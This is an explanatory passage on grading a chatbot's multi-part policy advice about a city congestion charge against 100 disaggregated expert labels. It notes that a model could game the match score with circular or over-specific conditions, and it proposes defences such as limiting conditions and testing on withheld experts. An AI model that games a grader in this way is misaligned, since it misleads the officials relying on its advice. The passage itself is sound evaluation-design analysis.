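An answer with several parts needs more than one score. Suppose a chatbot gives the official the experts' shares, states each camp's reasons, and adds this advice:

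> If your main priority is protecting low-income drivers, introduce the charge with rebates. If it is cutting traffic, introduce the full charge. If it is keeping the scheme cheap to run, don't introduce a charge.

A developer can grade most of this using the 100 disaggregated labels, which record each expert's vote, main priority and reasons. The table compares an answer that only recommends rebates with the mixed answer, assuming the mixed answer states everything accurately.

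| What the grader checks | Mixed answer | Rebates only |
|---|---|---|
| Camps that accept how the answer states their view | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 at most |
| Distance of the stated shares from 20, 50 and 30 | 0 | No shares stated |
| Experts whose vote matches the advice for their priority | 64 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Factual claims that the evidence supports | All | All |

The 64 matches come from the 30 experts who put low-income drivers first and want rebates, the 24 who put traffic first and want the full charge, and the 10 who put running costs first and want no charge. No other advice based on these three priorities could match more votes. A soft label keeps only the overall shares, so it wouldn't be enough for this check.

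The grader shouldn't average the four results, because an answer with perfect shares and an invented traffic forecast could then pass, even though the forecast might be what persuades the official. A minimum score for each part would prevent that. People should also do at least some of the grading, because automatic scores matched experts' judgements poorly in Edwards and colleagues' study of policy recommendations.

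A model could still score well and give bad advice. The easiest way to do this is with circular conditions. "If you want a full charge, introduce the full charge" and its two counterparts would match all 100 votes without helping anyone. Conditions can also be too specific. Dividing the experts into smaller groups never lowers the number of matches, and a separate condition for each expert would match all 100. The developer should therefore limit the number of conditions, base them on priorities instead of options, and test them on experts whose votes were withheld from the model.

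The labels also reward agreement with the experts, whether or not the experts are right. If all of them relied on the same faulty traffic model, the best-scoring answer would repeat its error. Because none of the experts chose a charge for outsiders only, an answer could get full marks without mentioning that option. It could also get full marks without mentioning a referendum the city had promised its residents.

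The scores also don't measure whether the advice fits the official's city. Eight experts put low-income drivers first but oppose any charge, and the grader counts them as misses. If these experts are right to doubt that the city would pay the rebates, the mixed answer's advice would fail the people it was meant to help.

A grader could test for this by adding to the question that state law forbids rebates. A model that had only learned how the experts voted might still recommend rebates. To grade the new answer, the developer would need the experts' second choices. In the rankings used earlier, 80 of the 100 experts preferred a full charge to no charge, but if the city had recorded only first choices, it would have to ask them again.
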